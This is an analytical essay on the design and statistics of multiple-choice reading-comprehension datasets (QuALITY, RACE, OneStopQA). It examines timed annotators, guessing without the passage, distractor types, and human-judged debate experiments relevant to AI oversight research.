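Most of the texts are science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. The rest are articles from the magazine *Slate* and a few other non-fiction sources. The average text has 5,159 tokens (words and punctuation marks), and Pang and colleagues put the reading time at 25 minutes in slides about the dataset. At that pace, a person can read about 140 tokens in 40 seconds.

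### Forty seconds to search, five to answer

Pang and colleagues recruited annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. To qualify, people had to read a passage of about 3,000 words, answer questions about it, and identify the ambiguous ones. Of the 148 people who tried, 45 passed, so the annotators were careful readers. They may also have been good guessers, since the SAT students who did well without the passages tended to have high verbal scores.

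Each task had ten questions about ten different texts, shown one at a time. Annotators could study a question and its four options for as long as they liked, then press a button to reveal the text and start a clock. For 40 seconds they could skim the text or search it for keywords with the browser's find function. The text then disappeared, and they had five more seconds to choose an answer. They could submit earlier, but a question left unanswered when time ran out counted as wrong.

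Annotators were told to make an educated guess when they weren't sure. Wrong answers carried no penalty, but anyone who left too many blanks would lose access to the work. The scores therefore include guesses by design. Blind guessers would get slightly under 25% if they sometimes missed the deadline.

Annotators earned $2.25 per task plus $0.20 for each correct answer, with slightly lower rates in the first of the six rounds. A task took 11 to 12 minutes, and the average bonus was $1.03, or about five correct answers out of ten. Someone who clicked at random would have earned an average bonus of $0.50 and finished much sooner, so the pay alone gave annotators little reason to search properly.

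To check that people were trying, Pang and colleagues included one catch question in every task, written to be answerable within the 45 seconds. Some asked who had spoken a quoted line, which a single search would find. Annotators got 83.8% of the catch questions right. Two people fell below 50% in a round and were dropped from the work, and both had also done badly that round when they had unlimited time. This is good evidence that most annotators made an effort, but weaker evidence that they could search well, because some catch questions had three clearly improbable options and could be answered without searching.

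Five annotators answered each question under these conditions. A question went into the HARD subset if at most two of them got it right and people with unlimited time could answer it.

The question writers had a financial interest in that outcome. They were 22 freelancers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. They earned $12.50 for writing ten questions about a text, plus $1.20 for each question that most timed annotators got wrong, as long as most untimed annotators agreed with the writer's answer and found the question clear. About 42% of questions earned this bonus. Between rounds, the writers learned how their questions had done and which distractors had been most tempting.

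Ordinary exam writers rarely have such an incentive. If a QuALITY writer made every correct answer noticeably long, annotators could learn to use this to guess, and the writer would lose money. The bonus probably led writers to avoid many obvious flaws in the options. But it rewarded them only for writing questions that hurried annotators got wrong, so any cues those annotators missed could have remained.

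### Accuracy with and without the time limit

The timed annotators answered 48.2% of the writers' questions correctly, for a chance-corrected score of 0.31.

People did far better with unlimited time. In the untimed validation, annotators from the same pool read a text and answered all 20 questions about it, which took them 50 to 60 minutes. Pang and colleagues used the majority answer to set the key and dropped questions that were ambiguous or had no majority answer, leaving 6,737 of the original 7,620. To estimate human accuracy, they had three new annotators answer each of 367 questions, and the majority answer matched the key on 93.5% of them.

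That figure is for a majority vote, so it isn't directly comparable with the 48.2%, which is an average over individual answers. In the main data collection, individual untimed annotators agreed with the key 91.2% of the time. This is a fairer comparison, although the figure is slightly inflated because the annotators' own answers helped set the key. The gap is still more than 40 points, so most people could not answer most questions as reliably in 45 seconds as they could by reading the text.

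Untimed accuracy was 89.1% on the HARD questions in the sample (about 18 errors on 165 questions) and 97.0% on the others, which Pang and colleagues call EASY (about 6 errors on 202). Some of the gap probably exists because HARD questions are harder even for careful readers, but some may come from faulty questions. If the answer key is doubtful, timed annotators will often disagree with it, and the question will look HARD for a reason unrelated to the text's length. Individual raters were also slightly less likely to call a HARD question answerable and unambiguous (92.8%, against 95.1% for EASY ones). The differences are small enough that faulty questions can't make up much of the HARD subset.

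### Which questions were HARD

HARD questions made up 49.9% of the final dataset. The share was 54.7% for Gutenberg stories, 40% for *Slate* articles, and 26.2% for the other non-fiction, though the last figure comes from only 30 texts. Articles may be easier to search than stories because they often state their main point in words that the question repeats. General knowledge may also help more with real subjects than with fictional ones.

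Accuracy probably differs less between the types of source than these shares do. When about half the answers are correct, raising accuracy by one percentage point raises the share of questions with at least three correct answers out of five by nearly two points. If all questions from the same type of source were equally difficult, the three shares would correspond to timed accuracies of about 47.5%, 55% and 63%.

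Pang and colleagues also asked untimed annotators how much of the text a person would need to answer each question. The annotators said at least a long paragraph or two for 81.3% of HARD questions and 73.9% of EASY ones, and at least a third of the text for only 26.1% and 21.7%. Annotators often disagreed, so the exact figures don't mean much, but the ratings don't suggest that HARD questions usually require the whole text. Many HARD questions may depend on a paragraph or two that people failed to find in time.

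The form of the question had little effect overall, with "what", "why" and "how" questions each splitting about evenly between HARD and EASY. In a sample of 500 that Pang and colleagues classified by hand, 13 of the 19 questions asking for an exception ("which of these is *not* a reason") were HARD, plausibly because a searcher may have to confirm the other three options. Of the 15 questions asking people to complete a phrase, 12 were EASY, perhaps because the phrase can be searched for. These counts are small, so they are only suggestive.

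Simple word matching barely beats chance on QuALITY. Pang and colleagues tried always choosing the option with the largest share of its words somewhere in the text, and got 26.6%. The rule can't separate options whose words all appear in the text, and a question may have several of these. Human searchers can do much more, such as looking up a character's name and reading the sentences around it, so the result doesn't show that searching in general was useless.

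### How reliable is the HARD label?

Five answers are not many for sorting questions into two groups. Suppose that each annotator has the same probability p of answering a question correctly, independently of the others. The probability that at least three of the five are right is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The table gives this probability for blind guessing, for the average accuracy in the first round, across all rounds and in the last round, and for a question that 80% of people can answer. The last column is the probability that two separate panels of five would give the question the same label.

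| Probability that each annotator is right | At least three of five right | Labelled HARD | Two panels agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (blind guessing) | 10% | 90% | 81% |
| 39.5% (first round) | 31% | 69% | 57% |
| 48.2% (overall) | 47% | 53% | 50% |
| 58.4% (last round) | 65% | 35% | 55% |
| 80% | 94% | 6% | 89% |

The label is fairly reliable for questions that people can only guess at and for those that nearly everyone can answer. But for a question near the overall average, a second panel would be as likely to reverse the label as to confirm it.

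The formula still roughly holds if annotators differ in ability, provided the five are drawn at random from the pool, because each answer then has the pool's average chance of being right. Applying one value of p to a whole round is a bigger simplification than treating annotators as equal, because some questions must be harder than others. If half of the questions in the first round had a timed accuracy of 19% and the other half 60%, the average would still be 39.5%, but about 37% of questions would get at least three correct answers, instead of 31%. The labels would also be more reliable, since fewer questions would be close to the cutoff.

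The overall share of HARD questions doesn't show how much the questions differ in difficulty. If every question had a timed accuracy of exactly 48.2%, chance alone would put about 53% of them in the HARD subset, close to the actual share of 49.9%. In that case, the panels that sorted the questions would have scored about 31% on the HARD questions and 68% on the rest, while new annotators would score 48.2% on both.

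Some evidence suggests that the real label reflects more than luck. The new untimed annotators, who had no part in the sorting, did worse on HARD questions than on EASY ones, and so do language models with access to the text. If the label reflected only luck, both should do equally well on the two groups. On the leaderboard that Pang and colleagues maintain, last updated in September 2024, the best system scored 83.1% on the full test set and 77.3% on its HARD questions, which implies about 89% on the EASY ones.

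Researchers could estimate how much luck contributed from the data Pang and colleagues have released, which include all five timed answers for each question in the training and development sets, anonymous annotator numbers, and the batch in which each question was written. If every question were equally difficult, all five annotators would be wrong on about 4% of questions and all five would be right on about 3%. Higher shares of both would show that the questions differ in difficulty.

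Even with a better estimate, an experimenter can't assume that new judges will do as badly on HARD questions as the original annotators did. A question counts as HARD only if the original annotators scored at most 40% on it. Some of those low scores were bad luck, so new people working under the same conditions should do somewhat better. Experimenters who reuse the questions, as Khan and colleagues did with a stricter subset, therefore need to measure their own judges' unaided accuracy.

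### Annotators improved over the six rounds

Average timed accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last. After correcting for chance, the score more than doubled, from 0.19 to 0.45. Pang and colleagues think the annotators probably developed new ways of searching for answers.

Some of the increase may have come from losing weaker annotators. Pang and colleagues removed 11 people for low accuracy, most after the first or second round. But even if all 11 had guessed blindly in the first round, and everyone had answered the same number of questions, the other 34 annotators would have averaged about 44%, so losing the 11 would explain only about 5 of the 19 points. The pay also went up after the first round, but only by about a ninth.

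The questions changed too. Writers had feedback to help them write questions the timed annotators would get wrong, and a bonus for succeeding, so their later questions should have been harder. If they were, the 19-point gain understates the annotators' improvement. But Pang and colleagues hired a second group of writers two months after the first, and the new writers had to learn the job from the beginning. Nobody gave the same questions to new and experienced annotators, so we can't separate the annotators' improvement from changes in the questions.

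Practice helped less in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The study used two-option QuALITY questions with a 90-second limit, and people learned after each answer whether they were right. Among those who did at least 50 tasks under the same condition, accuracy rose by only about 4 points. Even after adjusting for the higher chance rate, that is about a third of the gain in the speed validation.

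The QuALITY annotators had much more experience from which to learn what the question writers' right and wrong answers sounded like. Each of the 7,620 questions received five timed answers, for a total of 38,100, or about 850 per annotator if all 45 had done an equal share. The annotators also did the untimed validation, in which they read whole texts, answered questions by the same writers, and chose the best distractor for each.

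Annotators also saw the same texts more than once. Each text had 20 questions with five timed answers each, and at most 45 people gave those 100 answers, so an annotator answered more than two questions per text on average. The ten questions within a task came from different texts, but a text could reappear in a later task. An annotator might remember some of the plot or get a clue from an earlier question, as the SAT guessers did. This would have raised accuracy in every round, so it can't explain much of the improvement unless the repeats became much more frequent.

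The improvement matters for oversight experiments because overseers also gain experience. Suppose an experimenter measures people's unaided accuracy in their first week and then gives them an AI assistant for the next month. If they improve as much as the QuALITY annotators did, a useless assistant will seem to add 19 points. Parrish and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring both conditions over the same period, with each person switching between them in a random, balanced order.

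Timed accuracy would rise in the same way whether people got better at searching long documents or learned the habits of 22 freelance writers. Search skills should carry over to other documents, but knowing those writers' habits may not help an overseer recognise an AI system's false answers. Reporting accuracy on the catch questions for each round would have helped a little to distinguish the two, since better searching should raise accuracy on the ones that ask for the source of a quotation.

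### How much came from searching, and how much from guessing?

One of the EASY questions asks for a character's greatest fear:

- being disappointed
- losing his mind
- being lost and alone
- living forever

The correct answer is "being lost and alone". A timed annotator could have found it by searching for the character's name or the word "alone", or picked it because it sounds like something a science fiction character would fear. Either way, the trial records a correct timed answer and the question becomes EASY.

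Separating the two would require testing people with no time to see the text, which the speed validation didn't do. If people guessed at the chance rate of 25% whenever a search failed, the chance-corrected score of 0.31 means that searching succeeded on about 31% of questions. If they guessed with 40% accuracy, the same formula gives about 14%. The higher guessing rate is plausible because the best model trained to answer without the text scored 43.3%, though people may not notice the cues that a model uses.

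The improvement over the rounds is just as ambiguous. If guesses stayed at chance throughout, the share of successful searches rose from 19% to 45%. But accuracy would have risen by the same amount if that share had stayed at 19% and the accuracy of guesses had improved from 25% to about 48%. Both probably improved. I would be surprised if better guessing explained the whole gain, because the task gave people so much practice at searching.

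The 48.2% figure is also not a firm upper limit on what people could have guessed without the text. Having the text usually helps, but a hurried search can mislead, so people might have done better on some HARD questions without it. Someone might start with a correct hunch, find a distractor's wording in the text, and switch to the wrong answer. The question writers had a reason to write such distractors, because they earned a bonus when timed annotators failed.

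This limits what experimenters can learn from the HARD label if their judges will never see the text. At least three of five people failed to answer a HARD question after a short search, which suggests that the options didn't make the answer obvious. But an EASY question may also have well-written distractors, and people may have answered it only because the relevant sentence was easy to find in the text. Such a question would suit the experiment, but choosing only HARD questions excludes it along with the guessable ones.

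The released data don't include response times, which might have helped identify guesses, because annotators who answered within a second or two of seeing the text can't have searched it. A more direct method would be to ask for an answer before revealing the text and another afterwards. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar pilot, in which 32 judges answered without the passage and then again after up to five minutes with it. The judges had already seen quotations from the passage, so their first answers weren't pure guesses, but the same two steps without the quotations would have given the speed validation the no-text condition it lacked.

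## Guessing without the passage on RACE and OneStopQA, by people and by a trained model

In *STARC*, Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020) had people answer questions without the passage, a condition the speed validation didn't include. They also trained a language model to answer the same kind of question without the passage. Each person saw only one question per passage, so they couldn't use neighbouring questions to work out what the passage was about, as the SAT students had.

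Half the questions came from *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017), a dataset collected from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Teachers wrote the nearly 100,000 questions, each with four options, and followed no common plan for the wrong options. One question asks where the first postage stamp was made, and the options are "in England", "in America", "by Alice" and "in 1910". Without reading the story, anyone can rule out the last two because they don't name a place, and someone who knows a little postal history can answer the question.

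Berzak and colleagues wrote the other half themselves. Their dataset, OneStopQA, has 486 questions about 162 paragraphs from *Guardian* articles, and they designed the questions to be hard to answer by guessing.

### Four kinds of option

Every OneStopQA question has one option of each of these kinds:

- **A** is the key.
- **B** is a plausible misreading of the part of the paragraph that supports the key.
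- **C** draws on another part of the paragraph, which doesn't answer the question.
- **D** sounds plausible but has no support in the paragraph.

One paragraph is about Bolivia winning an exemption from the 1961 convention on drugs so that its indigenous people can chew coca leaves. The question is what the convention was for. The correct answer is "regulating international policy on drugs", which is close to the paragraph's own wording. The sentence that describes the convention also mentions the exemption, so a careless reader might choose B, that the convention was meant to discuss whether indigenous Bolivians should be allowed to chew coca. C is about the legal status of Bolivia's constitution, which comes up in the next sentence. D is about extradition agreements for drug traffickers. The paragraph never mentions extradition, but a drugs convention could easily have dealt with it.

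Someone who hasn't read the paragraph can probably rule out B and C, because Bolivia's internal affairs would be an odd purpose for an international convention. That leaves A and D, which both sound reasonable.

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for OneStopQA* gives another example, in which a woman learns that a museum has her grandfather's message in a bottle. The question asks how she found out, and the options are that the museum told her, that she happened to see it there, that she found it in her basement, and that a friend told her. The correct answer, A, is that the museum told her. It shares the museum with one wrong option and being told with another, so choosing the option that has most in common with the others (the convergence strategy) works here. A and B may often share material, because B misreads the same sentence that supports A. But the strategy would fail on the drugs question,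 where B and C resemble each other most.

Berzak and colleagues tried to limit such cues. They preferred four options with similar wording or four with distinct wording. If one option had to stand out, its type was supposed to vary evenly across questions so that standing out wouldn't help a guesser. They discouraged writers from making B the opposite of A, and they kept the options similar in length. Correct answers average 7.2 words, and the three types of distractor average 7.6, 8.1 and 6.9.

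RACE has no such controls. In *EMBRACE*, Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye (2023) checked 3,424 of RACE's high-school questions by hand and found overlapping options in 283. They also counted it as an error if three options were one type of thing and the fourth was another, because the mismatch might reveal the correct answer.

### How people and the model took the trial

Berzak and colleagues collected guesses from three valid participants for each of 1,296 question-passage pairs, 648 from each dataset. The OneStopQA pairs contain only 324 different questions, because each question appears with both an easy and a hard version of its paragraph. Nobody saw the paragraph before guessing, so each of these questions in effect received six guesses.

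The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Each answered two practice questions and then four that counted, and earned a bonus for every correct guess. After each guess they saw the correct answer and the passage. Berzak and colleagues excluded anyone who got a practice question wrong. The practice questions should have been easy, so this mostly removed people who weren't trying, though it may also have removed some poor guessers.

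Other participants answered the questions with the passage, or judged whether each question had exactly one correct answer. The three experiments had 2,916 participants in total, or 972 each. (Berzak and colleagues give 792 per experiment, which doesn't match their own total and is probably a misprint.)

The model was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. It trained on RACE's 87,866 training questions and their correct answers, without the passages, and then on part of OneStopQA. The people had at most five earlier questions from which to learn what a correct answer tends to look like, so the trial doesn't show how well people could guess after long practice.

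### How often they guessed correctly

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The chance rate is 25% throughout.

| | RACE, middle school | RACE, high school | RACE, overall | OneStopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, no passage | 42.8 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 31.9 |
| RoBERTa, no passage | 46.4 | 47.3 | 47.1 | 37.2 |
| RoBERTa, options only | 37.8 | 40.9 | 40.0 | 34.7 |
| People, with passage | 85.8 | 70.3 | 74.8 | 80.7 |

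The text of the paper gives slightly different figures for people without the passage, 39.5% and 32.1%. The overall RACE figures give the high-school questions more weight, to match their share of the dataset.

People beat chance on both datasets, but only slightly on OneStopQA, where they scored 31.9%. Random guessing on the same number of questions would usually score between 23% and 27%, so this result is unlikely to be luck. The chance-corrected score is 0.09 on OneStopQA and 0.19 on RACE. OneStopQA's careful design could plausibly explain the difference, but the datasets also differ in subject matter, vocabulary and type of question.

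RoBERTa guessed better than people on both RACE and OneStopQA. On RACE, it scored 40.0% from the options alone, about the same as people who also saw the question. Removing the question took away only 7 of the model's 22 percentage points above chance. The wording of the RACE options must therefore carry a good deal of information about the correct answer, and people who have seen only a handful of questions apparently can't make full use of it.

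Liusie and colleagues found signs that this information is specific to one group of question writers. They trained a similar model on the options alone from RACE++, an extended version of RACE. It scored 41.8% on new questions from that dataset but only 21.4%, below chance, on CosmosQA, a dataset of common-sense questions about short texts. A model also trained on the RACE++ questions scored 54.0% on CosmosQA. Learning to answer from the question seems to carry over to other tests, but what a model learns from the options alone may not.

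People also guessed the middle-school questions more easily than the high-school ones, while RoBERTa did slightly better on the high-school ones. The much larger vocabulary of the high-school exams could partly explain why people did worse on them, and so could faulty questions. For 22.5% of the high-school questions and 8.0% of the middle-school ones, all three judges said there was no single correct answer. A sensible guess can be marked wrong when a question has two defensible answers. RoBERTa may have avoided this drop because it was trained on more than twice as many high-school questions as middle-school ones.

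### Did people and the model guess the same questions?

People and RoBERTa both guessed correctly on 18% of the RACE questions and 12% of the OneStopQA questions. Berzak and colleagues call this overlap "fairly small". But neither guesser was right even half the time, so the overlap was bound to be small. A better comparison is with the overlap we'd expect if a person's success on a question had nothing to do with the model's. In that case, we can multiply the two accuracies:

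- RACE: 0.393 × 0.471 = 18.5%
- OneStopQA: 0.319 × 0.372 = 11.9%

People were right almost as often on the RACE questions that RoBERTa guessed correctly (about 38% of the time) as on all the RACE questions (39%).

If people and the model were finding the same clues, the overlap would be about 26% on RACE and 16% on OneStopQA. This estimate assumes that each guesser either can identify the answer or picks blindly, as the chance-corrected score does, and that the model can identify every answer that people can. The RACE result is clearly closer to the overlap expected if the two guessers' successes were independent. The OneStopQA result is less informative because both guessers relied mostly on luck, and lucky guesses succeed independently whatever clues the guessers use for the other answers.

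Berzak and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa picked up statistical regularities in its training questions that people find hard to spot. The model's score from the options alone fits this explanation, as does an experiment in *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Lin, Zou and Ding, 2021). Lin and colleagues trained RoBERTa and two other models on RACE with the passages included, then replaced one wrong option in each question with an irrelevant one. When the new option was "A, B and C", the accuracy of the larger version of RoBERTa fell from 84.6% to 29.7%. The models had evidently learned to favour certain options almost regardless of the question.

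Twenty people did no worse than usual on a small set of questions with similar replacements. They had the passages, though, so they could see that the new options were irrelevant. The result shows the model had a bias that these readers didn't share. People guessing without the passage might still be drawn to "A, B and C", since many students learn that such options are often correct.

The standard way of using these models may also have contributed. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues and by Liusie and colleagues, the model scores each option separately and the program then picks the one with the highest score. A model used this way can't compare options, so it lacks clues that people can use, such as two options being opposites or one sharing the most features with the others. If Berzak and colleagues used the same method, people and RoBERTa had partly different clues.

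### How far to trust the overlap

Each question had several human guesses but only one from the model, and Berzak and colleagues don't explain how they combined the human ones. Multiplying the human and model accuracies is correct if they compared each human guess with the model's. If they instead counted a question as guessed correctly when at least two of three people were right, the human figures would be about 34% on RACE and 24% on OneStopQA, assuming all questions in a dataset were equally hard to guess. The overlaps would then be about 16% and 9% if human and model success were independent, so the actual 18% and 12% would suggest a modest connection between them.

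The prediction also uses RoBERTa's accuracy on the full test sets, while people guessed on only some of the questions. If the model did a little better or worse on those questions, the prediction would change by about a point. Sampling error adds about two points either way, so a weak connection is possible even on the first reading.

A low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that people and machines guess differently, either, because two people may not agree much when they guess. Säuberli and Clematide (2024), in *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, asked six German speakers to mark answer options as true or false, first without the text and then with it. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Average kappa was 0.68 with the text and 0.14 without it.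 The 0.14 is a rough figure, because the study was small and each pair of people guessed on few of the same items. Still, it suggests that the successes of any two guessers will be only loosely related.

Berzak and colleagues could have checked this by comparing people who guessed on the same question. If two people's successes overlapped much more than a person's and RoBERTa's, that would be good evidence that people share clues the model doesn't use. The responses are public, so someone else could still make the comparison.

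The result is also compatible with a small group of questions that are easy for everyone, such as the 100 that Liusie and colleagues' model was most certain about, on which people scored 92%. These include what Google is mainly used for and whom the Make-A-Wish charity helps. But those 100 questions are less than 2% of the RACE++ test set, so they would raise the overall overlap by only about half a point even if both people and the model did far better on them than on the rest. A model's confidence can therefore identify some questions that people will guess easily, even if its correct answers overall are a poor guide to people's.

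### Which distractor to keep

The fixed option types in OneStopQA make it possible to estimate how much the choice of distractor matters when an experimenter keeps only one. Without the passage, people and RoBERTa chose the four types at these rates:

| | A (key) | B (misreading) | C (elsewhere in text) | D (not in text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31.9% | 21.1% | 19.5% | 27.5% |
| RoBERTa | 37.2% | 19.0% | 19.9% | 23.9% |

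People favoured D more strongly than the model, RoBERTa, did. Berzak and colleagues point out that the paragraph's details constrain the other options, whereas the writer of D can draw on general knowledge, which RoBERTa may not be able to use.

If removing two options doesn't change how people divide their choices between the other two, a person choosing between A and D would be right 31.9/(31.9 + 27.5) of the time, or about 54%. The figure would be about 60% with B as the distractor and about 62% with C. Chance is 50%, so keeping B instead of D would more than double the guesser's advantage over chance.

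The assumption is strong. About 41% of the guesses went to B or C, and without those options, the people who chose them would have to pick A or D. The share of correct guesses would be only 32% if they all switched to D and 72% if they all switched to A. They could easily favor one of the two. In the drugs example, someone who likes B because it is specific may prefer extradition agreements to a vague phrase about policy. The figures of 54% and 60% are therefore predictions for an experiment with two options, which Berzak and colleagues didn't run.

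Still, the choice rates show a problem with choosing the distractor that tempts readers most. When participants had the passage, 10.3% chose B, 6.8% chose C and 2.2% chose D. Berzak and colleagues intended this order, and *Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements* (2024), which uses questions of this kind with 360 readers, treats the four types as degrees of comprehension. But without the passage, D is the most tempting distractor. An experimenter who asks readers for the best distractor will probably get B, even though D would better stop a judge who can't see the text from guessing the answer.

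This may affect experiments that use QuALITY, because the people who picked its best distractors had read the whole text. In a debate, choosing D as the false answer would give the judge less of an advantage from guessing. But it would also make the false side easier to refute, because nothing in the passage supports D and the debater defending it will find little to quote.

### Rewriting questions after a guessing pilot

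Berzak and colleagues also used guessing while writing OneStopQA. In a pilot on Prolific, 96 people worked through each article, paragraph by paragraph. For each paragraph, they guessed the answer to a question, read the paragraph, and then answered the question again without looking back. Each question received 32 guesses.

Berzak and colleagues marked a question as guessable and considered rewriting it if more than 60% of people chose the key before reading. They used the answers given after reading to find other faults, for instance by rechecking a question if fewer than half of the readers chose the key or more than 30% chose the same distractor. After these revisions, they edited the options again to even out the average lengths of the four types.

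The 60% rule catches only very obvious cases. A question is marked if at least 20 of 32 people guess the correct answer. A question that half of all people could guess, which is twice the chance rate, would be marked only about one time in nine. But people in the pilot had already read the earlier paragraphs of the article, which probably made guessing easier than in the main trial, so a question that 50% of people could guess in isolation might have reached 60% in the pilot.

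Berzak and colleagues don't report guessing accuracy before the rewriting, so we can't tell how much the rewriting contributed to the low 31.9%. But the 31.9% comes from a separate trial of the finished questions, so it doesn't have the selection problem of QuALITY's HARD subset.

A pilot like this can also reveal problems that a reviewer would miss. Säuberli and Clematide asked their six participants to rate each question's quality, and told them that a good question should be answerable only after reading the text. The ratings were not clearly related to how easily people had guessed the answers. Participants seemed to care more about whether a question was answerable with the text than whether it was guessable without it. They gave perfect scores most often to questions written by GPT-4, which were easy to answer with the text but also easy to guess without it.

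Säuberli and Clematide also looked at why people could guess some questions. The most common reason was that the question was about a real event or a widely known fact. Questions about what the text itself said were harder to guess, because several options could be true of the world but only some were true of the text. A question writer can therefore make guessing harder by changing the question as well as the distractors. For example, asking what an article claims about a drugs treaty gives less away than asking what the treaty does.

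## Debate judges with 90 seconds of access to the text

In debate, two AI systems (or people standing in for them) argue for competing answers, and a judge who can't easily check them picks one. Each side is meant to expose the other's errors, so that the judge can find the right answer without doing all the work.

In April 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested a simplified version in which people wrote the arguments. They took questions from a draft of QuALITY and kept only the correct answer and one distractor. Fourteen freelance writers read the texts and argued for one of the two options in at most 500 characters, supported by one to three quotations, or "snippets". The arguments for the two options were independent, so neither side responded to the other.

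The judges were 194 workers from Mechanical Turk. They could study the question and its two options for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second clock, which revealed one of three things:

- the passage alone
- the passage, with snippets for both options
- the passage, with snippets and arguments for both options

Clicking on a snippet took the worker to its place in the text. When the 90 seconds ran out, everything disappeared and the worker had 30 more seconds to answer. No worker judged the same question under more than one condition. The passage-only condition resembles the speed validation, but with twice the time and half the options.

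### What the snippets and arguments added

Workers were least accurate with the passage alone and most accurate with snippets but no arguments. Parrish and colleagues report accuracy separately for three groups of questions, the largest with about half of the total. They don't give the sizes of the other two groups, but the overall averages must be roughly 65% to 69% with the passage alone, 73% with snippets, and 70% to 71% with snippets and arguments.

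Workers scored 20 points above chance in the full debate condition, but they scored at least 15 points above chance with the passage alone. Without that comparison, the full debate result might have looked like a success for debate. Adding the snippets raised scores by 5 to 8 points, and adding the arguments then lowered them by 2 or 3. Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect.

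The median worker took 57 seconds with arguments and 54 without, so most weren't running out of time. This makes it less likely that arguments lowered accuracy by leaving less time for the passage. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, those who reported reading the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who didn't, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. Nearly a quarter said they mistrusted and ignored the arguments.

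The passage-only score still reflects both searching and guessing. For example, one question is what showed that Si, a space pilot, was humble. The correct answer is that he didn't realize people at an exclusive bar would consider him a celebrity, and the distractor is his quaint behaviour at a banquet. A worker could choose correctly by finding the bar scene within 90 seconds, or by noticing that not knowing you're famous sounds humbler than being quaint.

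If workers guessed at random whenever a search failed, an accuracy of 67% would mean that searching succeeded on 34% of questions. If their guesses were 60% accurate, as those of Khan and colleagues' judges were without arguments, searching would have succeeded on only about 18%. Parrish and colleagues could easily have measured how accurately workers guessed without the text, since workers read the question and options before starting the clock. But the interface didn't let them choose an option until the clock was running.

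Some workers may not have searched at all. Workers earned $0.15 per task plus $0.40 for a correct answer, so clicking at random would average $0.35 per task, while 65% accuracy would average $0.41 but might take a minute per task. The main safeguard was the catch trials, about 10% of tasks. Workers lost access if they scored below 60% after at least five of these, but a random clicker would have a 50% chance of getting three or more of the first five right. But median accuracy on the catch trials was 88.9%, and the median time with the passage alone was 69 seconds, so most workers evidently tried.

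### The distractors that should have been harder

Parrish and colleagues kept a distractor if at least three of the five timed annotators in the speed validation had chosen it, or if more than half of the people who read the whole text had named it the best distractor. They discarded questions with no such distractor. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each way a distractor could qualify.

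| How the distractor qualified | Passage only | With snippets | With snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled timed annotators only | 70.2 | 74.0 | 71.2 |
| Named by readers only | 62.5 | 72.3 | 67.7 |
| Both | 68.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 |

Parrish and colleagues expected the opposite order in the passage-only condition, since a distractor that had fooled most people in 45 seconds should have been more likely to mislead people in a similar task. They suggest that workers found searching easier because they had more time and fewer options to look up, but acknowledge that this doesn't explain why accuracy was highest on these questions.

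Luck alone probably doesn't explain how often a distractor got at least three of the five votes. Writers received an average of 14.2 of each passage's 20 questions, and about half of the distractors qualified in both ways, so at least three annotators had agreed on a wrong answer for roughly 35% of all questions. If timed annotators were right 48.2% of the time and spread their errors evenly over the three distractors, this would happen on only about 12% of questions. Even blind guessing would produce only 31%.

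Luck should also have affected the readers' choices, and probably more strongly. Pang and colleagues had three readers for each training question and five for each of the others. If readers had picked distractors at random, more than half would have picked the same one on 78% of questions with three readers and 63% of those with five. Their actual agreement was low, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

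There's a simpler reason to doubt this explanation. At worst, luck would make the timed votes worthless, so distractors with three votes would be as tempting as the others, not less. Yet among the distractors named by readers, workers scored 68.0% on those that had also fooled the timed annotators and 62.5% on those that hadn't, which suggests that the first group was less tempting.

The 7.7-point gap between the two groups of questions that qualified in only one way could also be due to luck in the new trial. The released dataset has 1,472 questions, and three workers judged each one. If the two groups were equally large, the gap would be about three times its standard error, allowing for some variation in difficulty. If one group had only 100 questions, the gap would be about twice its standard error. The gap is probably real, but it's hard to be confident without the group sizes.

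The snippets are a better clue, because they shrink the gap from 7.7 points to 1.7. Quotations from the text shouldn't have helped so much if the readers' favourite distractors were defensible answers that the key had wrongly excluded. Readers seem instead to have had trouble finding the evidence.

One explanation that fits is that the timed annotators failed in two different ways. When three of them agreed on a wrong answer, they may have found a misleading sentence, and someone with 90 seconds could read further and correct the mistake. When their wrong answers were scattered over several options, they may have found nothing useful. No distractor would get three votes on such a question, but the question could still enter the experiment through the readers' choice. Another 45 seconds might not be enough to find the right place in the text, in which case a snippet would help a lot.

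This explanation works only if the readers-only group contains many scattered questions, because the group also includes questions that most timed annotators answered correctly. Anyone can check this against the timed answers that Pang and colleagues released. Parrish and colleagues could also check whether the gap shrinks or reverses among the pilot judges who had only 60 seconds.

The choice of distractor changed the baseline considerably. The chance-corrected score was 0.40 with distractors that had fooled only timed annotators and 0.25 with distractors that only readers had named. The OneStopQA results suggested that readers' favourite distractors would be poor at fooling people who can't see the text. But people with 90 seconds of access may be different, because they can find enough of the story to be misled by it.

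### Practice, ability and time

The workers gained about four points with practice, mostly after their first 20 tasks, and the gain was similar in all three conditions. This suggests they weren't mainly learning to search, since that should have helped most when they had the passage alone, without snippets to point them to the right place. Parrish and colleagues think workers may just have become familiar with the task or worked out a moderately effective strategy.

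Some workers were consistently better than others. Accuracy with the passage alone correlated with accuracy with snippets (r = 0.30) and with snippets and arguments (r = 0.43). The correlation between the two conditions with snippets was only 0.15, which is odd if the same skill mattered throughout. But some workers did as few as ten tasks per condition, and ten two-option questions are too few to measure a person's ability well, so the true correlations are probably higher. The correlations also don't show whether the better workers were good at searching or good at guessing.

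Workers who spent longer on each task were no more accurate on average. Extra time may still have helped them, because a good searcher may finish early while a poor one uses the whole 90 seconds and still does worse.

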